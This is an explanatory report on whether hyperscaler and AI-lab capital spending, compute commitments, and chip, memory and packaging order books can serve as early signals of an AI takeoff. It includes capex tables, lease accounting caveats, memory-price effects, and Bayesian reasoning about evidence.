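# Capital spending and compute demand as early signals of an AI takeoff

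## What is an AI takeoff, and why look for it in hardware spending?

An AI takeoff is a period when progress in artificial intelligence speeds up far beyond past rates, and its effects on the economy then do the same. Researchers disagree about whether one is coming, how long it would last and what would drive it. Companies that build AI, and those that rent computers to them, spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips, data centers and electricity. Relative to the size of the US economy, frontier AI companies are deploying more capital than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program combined (Chan, Winter and colleagues, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026). Many people treat this spending as a forecast of how fast AI will advance.

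Most of the money buys compute, the computing power that companies use to train, test and run AI models. Compute comes mainly from accelerators, chips built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Spending on accelerators, and on the servers and buildings that house them, counts as capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on assets that last for years.

### Takeoffs, intelligence explosions and two kinds of growth

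"Far beyond past rates" is vague, and people have tried to define it more precisely. Tom Davidson, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that the AI is good enough to do the tasks and that there is enough compute to run a copy for every person now doing them.

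By a second definition, a takeoff is slow if world economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The essay *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points to a flaw in this definition: AI can improve steadily for years while it is still too small a part of the economy to noticeably affect total output. Suppose AI starts at 1% of output and triples every year while the rest of the economy stays the same size. Total output grows 2% in the first year and about 43% in the fourth, even though the AI sector's growth rate hasn't changed, so someone watching only GDP would notice the takeoff late.

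An intelligence explosion is a takeoff driven by AI systems improving AI systems in a self-reinforcing loop. The phrase comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, whom Ord (2026) quotes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a machine better than itself. For Chan and colleagues, the threshold is reached when advances that would otherwise take years arrive in months or less. People also call the loop recursive self-improvement, but they use that term in very different ways. Ord applies it even where humans still do almost all of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that the company is "not there yet."

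A takeoff doesn't have to be an explosion. A very large supply of chips, running models that people improve at the usual pace, might transform the economy too. So it helps to separate growth that comes from more hardware from growth that comes from better software, and Ord's paper has a compact way to do it. If AI systems do the research, the amount of AI labor is

L = C × A

where C is the compute devoted to the work and A is the efficiency with which the software turns compute into work. Take a company whose systems do the work of 10,000 researchers. It can reach 20,000 by doubling C, which means buying or renting as many chips again. It can also reach 20,000 by doubling A, on the chips it already has. Chip orders would reveal the first route and not the second. (Ord notes that this is strictly a model of more labor, not of cleverer labor, and so probably a lower bound on what could happen.)

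The two routes also differ in speed. Chan and colleagues observe that a company can use an improved model for further research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. They therefore focus on what is often called a software intelligence explosion, which comes from better algorithms on a roughly fixed stock of hardware.

In practice both factors grow together, and separating them takes some statistics. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, compares the capability of frontier models with the compute used to train them and attributes to software the gains that extra compute doesn't explain. A similar gap appears when models run. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, in November 2026, the capacity to serve AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year while compute capacity had grown 2.6 times. Each unit of compute therefore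 supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Some of that gain may come from newer chips that suit agents better, so it doesn't measure software progress alone, but you couldn't detect it just by counting chips.

### What compute is for

Companies use compute for training, for research experiments and for inference.

Training produces a model in two stages, which Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In pretraining, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and so in effect to compress it. In reinforcement learning, it learns to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant.

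AI companies run experiments to decide what to train and how. As Tadepalli (2026) explains in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, researchers, human or AI, come up with ideas and need compute to test which of them work, so neither ideas nor compute is much use without the other. Experiments also take far more of the budget than the word "training" suggests. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year. The rest went to trial runs at various scales, synthetic data and unreleased models. Because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, final runs probably account for a larger share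 of the calculations performed than of the spending.

Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. Most inference serves customers, but some now supports research, because AI agents inside the labs write code and run experiments.

Companies differ in how they split compute between research and serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference. The R&D share was higher in 2024. Anthropic leans further towards research. Epoch AI estimates that it spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing gives a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of that went to R&D and an estimated less than a third to serving customers, as Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing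 shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

Total hardware spending includes both research compute, which an intelligence explosion would draw on, and inference compute, which an ordinary boom in a popular product would draw on. An accelerator costs the same for either use, so a rise in total spending doesn't show which use is growing. The total also includes a great deal of computing that has little to do with frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch's median figures for five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, and the AI labs of Meta and SpaceX) add up to about 3.5 times OpenAI's amount, which suggests that the five together had roughly a third to a half of the total.

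### The chain from belief to effect

Hardware spending comes partway through a longer sequence. Companies that expect AI to become more capable, or to sell better, order chips and power. Builders put up data centers, technicians install the machines, customers pay to use them, and eventually the economy produces more than it otherwise would. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) give a less detailed version of this sequence for technologies with economy-wide uses, in which better capability and lower cost come first, then investment and adoption, then measurable productivity gains and changes in jobs.

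Indicators early in the chain move with what buyers believe about the future, while later ones move with what customers do now. The timings below are rough, and they get longer when chips, memory or grid connections run short.

| Link in the chain | Indicators | Driven by | Timing relative to working capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected capability | Share prices; guidance (a company's own forecast of its spending) | Expectation | Earliest; prices react within days, guidance looks some quarters ahead |
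| Orders | Purchase commitments; suppliers' backlogs; power contracts | Expectation | Quarters ahead for chips, often years for power |
| Construction | Data-center building; capex; AI investment's share of GDP growth | Expectation | A year or more ahead for buildings, months or less for servers |
| Installed capacity | Accelerators in service; power they draw | Earlier expectation | The reference point |
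| Use | Tokens served (the small units of text in which companies count model use); GPU rental prices | Usage, though rental prices also reflect hopes | Simultaneous |
| Revenue | Sales of AI services and cloud computing | Usage | Simultaneous, but published up to a few months later |
| Output | Productivity; growth from the use of AI | Usage | Years behind |

Two entries are easy to misread. Data-center construction is a leading indicator of demand for computing because, as Soto and colleagues explain, companies put up the building before they fill it. AI investment's share of GDP growth is evidence about orders, even though GDP measures output, because a server adds to investment in the quarter when a company buys it, whether or not it ever does anything useful. Strong growth from data centers therefore doesn't show that the people who use AI have become more productive. Soto and colleagues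 note that with earlier technologies of this kind, productivity trailed investment by years.

As of July 2026, investment was booming and financial markets were responding strongly to news about AI, but aggregate output and employment data showed only limited signs of a broad transformation.

The chain also contains feedback. Strong revenue this quarter raises expectations, which raise next quarter's orders, so an indicator driven by expectations can partly reflect use. The labs can also be well ahead of the later links, because they use their best models internally first.

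### Why look at spending at all?

The best evidence of an intelligence explosion would probably come from inside the AI companies. Chan and colleagues say that much of the relevant data exists only there, and that substantial automation of research could happen without outsiders seeing it. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports what AI researchers said would change their minds. Coding ability was the most concrete near-term answer and came up eight times, while a large boost in researchers' productivity came up three times. Two participants said they would watch for companies that keep their best models to themselves for a competitive edge, which is hard for outsiders to see.

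Companies have begun to publish some of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers measures of how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. But these disclosures are voluntary, and Chan and colleagues call the coverage incomplete and uneven.

Hardware spending, by contrast, is an early and public indicator. Listed companies must report capital spending every quarter under accounting rules. Chips, buildings and power lines are hard to hide, and the people who order them stand to lose money if they are wrong. But companies spend so early that the indicator measures what they believe will happen.

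### When a signal counts as evidence

A rise in spending is evidence of a coming takeoff only as far as it is more likely with a takeoff coming than without one. The size of the rise doesn't settle this. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the point exact:

odds after the signal = odds before × (chance of the signal if a takeoff is coming ÷ chance of the signal if none is)

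The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. At 1, the signal is worthless, however dramatic it looks.

In an example with invented numbers, an analyst gives a takeoff within the next ten years a 20% chance, and then capex doubles. The analyst thinks a doubling is 90% likely if a takeoff is coming and 60% likely if not, since companies also build for ordinary growth. Out of 100 possible worlds, a takeoff is coming in 20, and capex doubles in 18 of those. It also doubles in 48 of the other 80. So 18 of the 66 worlds with a doubling lead to a takeoff, or about 27%. With a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the doubling raises the analyst's estimate by only seven percentage points.

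With the same numbers, if capex had failed to double, the analyst would be in one of 34 worlds, only two of which lead to a takeoff. The estimate would drop from 20% to about 6%. When a signal is likely either way, its absence can be more informative than its presence. This result depends on the assumption that capex doubles in 90% of takeoff worlds. If a takeoff could come mostly from better software on existing chips, the chances of a doubling with and without a takeoff would be closer together, and neither outcome would change the estimate much.

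The analyst also can't multiply in a new likelihood ratio for every headline. A second signal with a ratio of 1.5 would raise the estimate from 27% to 36%, but only if it were independent of the first, both when a takeoff is happening and when it isn't. A cloud company's capex, Nvidia's sales and a server maker's backlog often reflect the same purchase, so treating them as three separate signals would make the analyst overconfident.

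The test also applies to indicators that show no change. Flat productivity figures in 2026 are weak evidence against a takeoff, because the usual lag would keep them flat for now whether or not one had begun.

### What investors believe, and whether they are right

The phrase "the market expects AI to transform the economy" raises the questions of what the people spending the money believe and whether they are right. High capex is direct evidence only about what they believe, and even that evidence needs careful interpretation. A company may build because it expects a takeoff, because it expects decent returns from ordinary software, or because it fears that a rival will build instead.

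Whether hardware spending is an early signal of a takeoff depends on what the buyers know that others don't. Staff at a leading lab see its models before anyone else, so a lab's decision to commit money could reveal private information. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. But OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from hyperscalers (the largest cloud data center operators, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google) and from newer firms such as CoreWeave. Much of the capital spending behind frontier AI therefore appears in the accounts of these companies, which can invest without a view on intelligence explosions as long as they believe the labs will pay the rent.

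If those landlords and their lenders base their views on public benchmarks and sales figures, an analyst who has already taken that data into account learns nothing more about a takeoff from their actions.

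## How much is being spent, and what do the figures count?

At the end of October 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expected to spend a combined $720 billion to $740 billion on capex that year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their third-quarter spending at over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. In all of 2022, the four companies spent about $150 billion.

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) takes the figures up to 2025 in the table below from company accounts. The 2026 column shows the companies' own forecasts from October, except for Oracle, a smaller cloud company, whose forecast dates from June. The 2027 column shows Wachter and Wachter's estimates, based on each company's contracts, leases and revenue plans.

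| Capex, $ billions | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 guidance | 2027 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 | 195 |
| **These four** | 150 | 141 | 219 | 360 | 720–740 | 985 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 105 |
| **All five** | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 785–805 | 1,090 |

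Through 2025, Microsoft's figures are for fiscal years ending in June, and Oracle's are for fiscal years ending in May. Microsoft's 2026 figure is for the calendar year, so the increase from 2025 to 2026 in its row is larger than the one-year increase in its spending.

As of October, the companies had given no dollar figures for 2027. Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expected a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars from the four is likely, which is close to the $985 billion in the table. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, forecasts over $1.5 trillion, but its figure covers the five companies above plus ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. For 2026 it puts these nine companies at $957 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). Subtracting the five American companies'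 own figures leaves roughly $160 billion for the four Chinese companies, unless TrendForce's figures for the American companies are higher than their own.

### How the plans for 2026 changed

Fitzgerald recorded the companies' guidance for 2026 at three points in the year.

| 2026 capex guidance, $ billions | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
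| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| **Total** | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Measured at the midpoint of each range, the total rose by about $85 billion, or 13%, between January and October. Microsoft accounts for $30 billion of that increase, which is the least certain part because the company's January figure was an outsider's estimate.

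Some of the upward revision came from higher prices rather than from companies wanting more compute. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, gave the cost of memory chips as the main reason for adding $20 billion, according to ABC News' *Amazon's 3Q results miss analysts' estimates* (2026). When Meta raised its range in the spring, it also cited the price of components, especially memory, and competition for land, power and skilled workers.

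Microsoft's cut, the only one, is just as easy to misread. The company forecast more than $50 billion of capex for the third quarter but spent $45.2 billion, according to *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* (Bishop, 2026). It then lowered its plan for the year by $5 billion. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, attributed the shortfall to late deliveries of capacity from other companies and added that "we still have demand that exceeds supply", according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). If she is right, the cut reflects delays by builders and suppliers and provides almost no evidence about what Microsoft expects from AI.

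Microsoft's plan also shows how easily a headline total can be wrong. In the spring, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* gave a total already as high as October's. Adding $200 billion for Amazon, the top of the ranges for Alphabet and Meta, and $190 billion for Microsoft in calendar 2026 reproduces that total. But Wachter and Wachter gave $175 billion for Microsoft in June, as did Microsoft's guidance in July. Either Microsoft cut its plan twice, or the $190 billion was for a different twelve months, which is an easy mistake to make because Microsoft's fiscal year starts in July.

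### What capex includes and leaves out

In its simplest form, capex is the cash a company pays for property and equipment in a given period, whatever the equipment is for. Amazon's $220 billion covers robots and satellites as well as data centers, and its baseline spending has always included warehouses. Fitzgerald counts $78.7 billion for Amazon in the third quarter, of which AWS, its cloud division, accounted for $51.1 billion. The other $27.6 billion is more than half of Alphabet's total capex. Even the AWS share is not all for AI, because AWS also runs many ordinary websites and databases.

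The capex total also combines buildings and chips, although a building may last for decades and a server for about six years. The mix can shift while the total changes slowly. About 75% of Microsoft's third-quarter capex went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, up from half in the same quarter a year earlier, according to Cailian Press (财联社), in *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). Total capex grew 30%. These figures imply that spending on short-lived assets, which can soon do useful work, roughly doubled from about $17 billion to about $34 billion, though higher memory prices explain some of the increase.

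**Finance leases.** Companies also get data centers and servers by leasing them. Accountants treat some long leases, called finance leases, much like a purchase with borrowed money. Wachter and Wachter found that the big companies don't agree on how to count them. Microsoft's total includes finance leases when they begin. Meta adds the repayments of principal as it makes them. Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle report plain cash capex. Suppose each of them took $10 billion of servers on a five-year finance lease. Microsoft's headline would rise by $10 billion at once, Meta's by roughly $2 billion a year for five years, and Amazon's wouldn't rise at all. (Fitzgerald adds Amazon's finance leases back in, so his quarterly figures for the company don't quite match its guidance, which is for cash.)

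**Leases not yet begun.** A company can sign a lease years before the building is ready. Until the lease starts, the obligation appears only in the notes to the accounts. Microsoft had $92.7 billion of these leases in June 2025, $155.1 billion in December and $196.6 billion in March 2026, with start dates running into fiscal 2031. The total more than doubled in nine months, to more than a full year of Microsoft's capex. It is probably a better measure of what Microsoft expects than capex, which mostly reflects earlier decisions.

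**Purchase commitments** are contracts to buy goods or capacity later. Alphabet reported $924 billion of them at the end of September 2026, plus $152 billion in leases not yet begun and similar obligations. The $924 billion is more than four and a half times Alphabet's planned capex for the year, but not all of it is future capex. The contracts also cover energy, which is a running cost, and inventory, which includes parts for the TPU systems that Alphabet sells to other companies.

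Some of Oracle's customers pay in advance for the hardware that will serve them or supply their own GPUs, and Oracle excludes both arrangements from its capex. Its capex figure therefore measures how much of its own capital is at risk and understates how much AI hardware its data centers hold.

**Other companies' spending.** The table above also leaves out the neoclouds, newer firms whose main business is renting out accelerators. Wachter and Wachter estimate that four of them (CoreWeave, Crusoe, IREN and Lambda), together with Elon Musk's xAI, spent about $17 billion in 2024 and $38 billion in 2025. The 2025 amount would add a tenth to the big five's total for that year. They treat all of this spending as additional, because a hyperscaler that buys computing from a neocloud normally books the payments as a running cost. But late deliveries from other companies reduced Microsoft's capex,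 so Microsoft must count at least some outside capacity as its own, and adding up both sides' spending could count that capacity twice.

Partnerships also keep some spending out of a company's capex figures. Meta owns 20% of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029. About $33 billion of the spending will therefore not appear as Meta's capex during construction. Chip purchases can also be kept out of these figures. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, describes a financing vehicle with about $35 billion of debt that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Tracing that purchase would require the filings of four other companies.

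### Did spending double in 2026?

These definitions can change how fast spending appears to grow. For the same four companies in 2025, Wachter and Wachter's figures add up to $360 billion, while Tom's Hardware, using a count by the *Financial Times*, reports $410 billion. Under the October guidance, capex in 2026 would be double the first total but a little under 80% higher than the second.

Nearly all of the difference seems to come from Microsoft. Alphabet's and Meta's figures are hard to dispute, and Amazon's published figures are close: $132 billion in Wachter and Wachter's table and $128 billion in the ABC News report (probably because the lower figure subtracts money from asset sales and incentives). Subtracting these three companies' spending from the $410 billion total leaves about $115 billion for Microsoft, compared with $65 billion in the table. The $65 billion covers the year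 to June 2025, so it leaves out the second half of 2025, when spending grew fast, and includes the second half of 2024, when spending was lower. Finance leases probably explain the rest of the gap.

Microsoft's capex is on course to grow by about half in 2026, based on the calendar-year figure. Comparing $170 billion with $65 billion would instead give growth of 160%.

### How much of the rise is price?

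A dollar of capex bought less memory in 2026 than in 2025. Servers need ordinary memory (DRAM), flash storage, and high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor to supply it with data quickly. In April, the research firm Gartner (2026) forecast that DRAM prices would rise 125% over the year. Long Yue's *AI存储税* ("AI storage tax") reports a steeper rise for servers, citing TrendForce's estimate that contract prices for server DRAM rose 64% in the second half of 2025 and would rise about another 270% in 2026. Together, these increases would take the price to roughly six times its mid-2025 level.

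The companies' own statements give a rough idea of how much this added to their budgets. Hood attributed $25 billion of Microsoft's $190 billion plan to higher prices for memory and components. If that plan was for calendar 2026, higher prices account for about a third of the planned increase over 2025. Amazon added $20 billion to its plan in July, mainly but not only because of memory prices, and that is a little over a fifth of its increase from 2025 to 2026. Its original plan may already have allowed for some inflation, so the share due to higher prices could be larger. Higher prices probably explain a substantial minority of the 2026 rise at these two companies, while most of it is probably a real increase in what they are buying.

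TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), published in August, implies a much larger role for memory. It puts DRAM and flash together at 47% of the big cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027. These are shares of all spending, not of the increase, so they aren't directly comparable with Microsoft's $25 billion. The 2027 figure is hard to believe. Alphabet put about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure into servers and networking, and the rest into data centers. Even if all of that 65% had gone on memory and none on processors, memory's share would have been below 68%. The 2027 figure also looks too high compared with forecast world sales. TrendForce was then expecting about $1.3 trillion of capex from its nine companies in 2027, and 68% of that is roughly $880 billion. Gartner forecasts that memory makers will sell a little over $1 trillion worth to the whole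 world, including for phones and laptops, which would leave very little for other buyers.

In October, TrendForce raised its forecast of capex growth in 2027 from 50% to 60%. EconoTimes lists three causes: complete servers will cost more, shortages are pushing up component prices, and some suppliers want payment in advance. The first two are price increases, and the third moves spending earlier without adding chips. So the extra couple of hundred billion dollars in a headline is not evidence that anyone plans to install more compute.

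The same forecast allows a rough split between price and quantity. TrendForce expects sales of AI servers to grow from about $479 billion in 2026 to nearly $920 billion in 2027, while the number shipped grows by almost 36%:

growth in value = growth in number × growth in average price

1.92 ≈ 1.36 × 1.41

The average AI server would therefore cost about 41% more, and that increase would add slightly more to spending growth than the rise in the number of servers.

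Part of the 41% reflects more capable servers rather than inflation. Buyers are moving to systems that fill an entire rack, such as Nvidia's VR200, and newer machines do more work than the ones they replace. Epoch AI estimates that compute capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, which suggests that compute can grow faster than spending even during a memory shortage. Price increases also matter less for some sellers than for others. Dell's revenue from AI servers doubled in a year mainly because it sold more of them, and to a lesser extent because prices rose. Counting chips, weighted by their performance, is a better way to estimate how much compute is coming than adjusting capex for inflation.

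### What the AI labs have promised to spend

Capital spending is nearly useless for tracking the AI labs themselves. OpenAI reported just $46 million of it in one quarter (Dina 2026, *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*), though the company spent $34 billion in total in 2025 (Stan 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). The rent it pays for compute counts as an operating expense, not capital spending.

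The figures to watch for the labs, then, are their plans and contracts. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that its compute bill would be around $600 billion. A presentation in July put it at $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Both numbers are targets that OpenAI gave to people it wanted money from and can revise again, so they reflect what it hopes to spend more than what it is obliged to spend.

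Anthropic's numbers are firmer, because they come from the filing for its stock market listing, but they still depend on who is counting. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, counted $542 billion to $567 billion, made up of $417 billion for deals that start in 2026 or 2027 and $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. Forlini separately lists up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX and $125.2 billion of rent, over five years, for data centers that partners will run for Anthropic alone. An amended filing in November gave a total of $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, up from $895.4 billion in an earlier filing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic's commitments therefore barely grew between the two filings, and almost all of the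 difference between Forlini's $567 billion and the $900.9 billion comes from what each total includes.

The timing of the payments is more informative than the total. About half of the $900.9 billion falls due after 2030, some of it as late as 2045. Only $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026. Anthropic's compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a rate of about $22 billion a year, so on paper the company has committed to roughly tripling its spending within about a year.

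Some of these commitments are easier to cancel than others. Anthropic must pay for some capacity even if it goes unused, while its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). But its first contract with SpaceX, at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, let either side leave with 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital's *meet the father of claude*. Such a contract adds as much as $45 billion to a headline total, but commits Anthropic to only about three months of payments, or $3.75 billion.

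SpaceX's deals with Anthropic also make its capex a less reliable measure of its own AI effort. SpaceX now owns xAI and its Colossus data centers, but part of the hardware serves Anthropic, a competitor that rents on a large scale. The same overlap affects the hyperscalers. Anthropic has promised to spend over $100 billion on AWS over ten years, and Wachter and Wachter based their 2027 estimate for Amazon partly on the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic have reserved there. Adding the labs' commitments to the hyperscalers' capex would count many of the same chips twice, once when Amazon buys them and again when the labs pay to use them.

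Anthropic's contracts are some evidence of what it expects, because the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that it plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible, so that it can still pay its bills if demand is low. If Anthropic followed that rule when it signed the contracts, its commitments are closer to the least it expects to need than to its best guess of what it will need.

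## How far ahead do chip, packaging and memory orders look?

Capex mostly records equipment that has already arrived. Companies place orders earlier, and much earlier in a shortage. By November 2026, for example, Nvidia had supply agreements running to the end of the decade. How far ahead an order book is useful depends on how long it takes to make an accelerator and the much longer time it takes to build the factories.

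### From order to working server

An order for one of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, which began shipping in August 2026, starts work at several companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processors by building up circuits layer by layer on a silicon wafer. Meanwhile, SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron makes the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking thin memory chips and wiring them together vertically. Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory into one accelerator, or GPU. TSMC's version, CoWoS, places them side by side on a silicon base and mounts the base on a substrate, a small multilayer board that carries signals to the rest of the server. A manufacturer such as Foxconn assembles 72 GPUs into a rack, and technicians install it in a data center.

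The times below are approximate, and they assume that the order doesn't have to wait in a queue.

| Stage | Time for one order | Time to add capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Processor wafer | 3–5 months | 2–3 years for a new factory, plus time to raise output |
| HBM | Over 6 months, alongside the wafer | 2–4 years for a new factory, less in an existing building |
| Advanced packaging | 1–2 months | About a year in an existing building |
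| Server and rack assembly | Weeks | Months |
| Installation | Weeks, if the site is ready | 2–3 years for a new site |

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the slowest part to make, so it limits how soon new systems can be delivered. TrendForce estimated in 2024 that HBM takes more than two quarters from wafer start to finished package. Packaging the memory with a processor, assembly and installation bring the total to roughly eight to ten months. Installation can be very quick. In 2024 xAI set up 100,000 GPUs at its Colossus data center in 122 days, in an existing factory building.

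In January 2026, TSMC planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion on capex that year, up from about $41 billion in 2025. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, told analysts that this money would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027. TSMC's capex therefore reflects the demand it expects in 2028 and 2029. The company hears its customers' plans and would have to pay for any empty factories itself.

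Packaging capacity grows faster. TSMC set aside 10% to 20% of its 2026 budget, or about $5 billion to $11 billion, for packaging, testing and a few smaller items. It more than doubled its CoWoS capacity in 2024 and aimed to double it again in 2025. Nvidia is also paying for capacity at other companies. In November 2026 it announced that it was working with two packaging specialists, Amkor and SPIL, and that the Taiwanese company Kinsus would expand the substrate capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. Kinsus expects to start production in the second half of 2027 and to have the additional capacity in the third quarter of 2028, so adding capacity for even a fairly simple component can take almost two years.

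New memory factories can take even longer. Micron began work on a site in New York State in January 2026 and expects it to start supplying chips in 2030.

### The bottleneck in late 2026

Memory is the most likely bottleneck. HBM needs about three times as much wafer area as ordinary memory for the same number of bits, so each wafer moved to HBM makes ordinary memory scarcer. Prices have risen as a result, as the Gartner and TrendForce forecasts in the previous section showed. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, chief financial officer Colette Kress described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and predicted higher prices in 2027. She expected Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of the goods sold, to fall from 75% to between 71% and 72% in the quarter ending in January 2027. On Nvidia's forecast revenue of $130 billion for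 that quarter, the drop would reduce gross profit by about $4 billion to $5 billion.

But a high price shows only that memory is scarce across the market. Nvidia can outbid most other buyers, and something else may limit how many accelerators it ships. In January Wei said customers had told him that TSMC's own chips were the bottleneck. When an analyst asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in August what the key constraint was, he didn't name a component but talked about demand and the two or three years it can take to secure land, power and a building.

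For some buyers, having a site ready clearly comes before getting chips. According to Cailian Press (财联社), Nvidia said in November that it allocates chips mainly by whether a customer has a data center ready and funding in place. However early a company orders accelerators, it can't use them without power, which the next section covers.

### How far Nvidia can see

Nvidia tells investors how much revenue it expects based on what its customers plan to buy. In November 2025 it reaffirmed a figure of about $500 billion for its Blackwell and Rubin generations between early 2025 and the end of 2026, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*. Nvidia had already delivered part of that total, so the figure is not a backlog.

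Nvidia's data center revenue from February 2025 to October 2026 was about $465 billion. The company expects total revenue of $130 billion for the quarter ending in January 2027 (Oreskovic, 2026, *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*). If data centers keep their usual share of that, their two-year total will be about $585 billion. Some of this came from the older Hopper chips, but probably not enough to bring the rest down to $500 billion. The visible revenue was therefore closer to a minimum than to a central forecast, which makes sense in a boom, because customers kept ordering after Nvidia gave the number.

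However, when Nvidia gave the $500 billion figure, it also reported that large orders it had hoped for from China had never arrived, because of politics and local competition.

In August 2026 Nvidia forecast revenue a full year ahead, which Huang said it had never done before. It expected revenue to grow by about 70% in fiscal 2028, the year that ends in January 2028. Kyal (2026) reported in *Nvidia postQ* that analysts had expected 44%. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* that Nvidia raised the forecast to 75% in November. Nvidia's three reported quarters and its forecast for the fourth add up to about $424 billion for fiscal 2027, so 75% growth would bring fiscal 2028 revenue to about $740 billion. Some of the increase will come from Nvidia's price rises, which take effect at the start of the fiscal year.

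A longer quarter can also make growth look faster than it is. The quarter ending in January 2027 has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13, so revenue of $130 billion would be 12% more than in the previous quarter but only about 4% more per week.

### What Nvidia has promised its suppliers

Nvidia's purchase commitments could cost it far more than a wrong forecast would, and they have grown much faster than its sales. The first commitment figure in the table below comes from Boardroom Alpha's copy of a company filing, the next two from Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*, and the last from Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. The third column is what Nvidia paid for the goods it sold that quarter, and the fourth divides the commitments by that amount.

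| End of quarter | Supply commitments, $ billions | Cost of goods sold, $ billions | Quarters covered at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 50 | 15 | 3.3 |
| April 2026 | 119 | 20 | 5.8 |
| July 2026 | 279 | 24 | 11.6 |
| October 2026 | 390 | 29 | 13.4 |

Thirteen quarters overstates the horizon, because Nvidia plans to sell far more each quarter than it does now. If fiscal 2028 revenue were $740 billion, with the gross margin of 72% to 73% that Nvidia expects, its cost of sales that year would be about $200 billion. If sales then stopped growing, the $390 billion would last about two years from October 2026, which is still a long time in a business where a product generation lasts a year or two.

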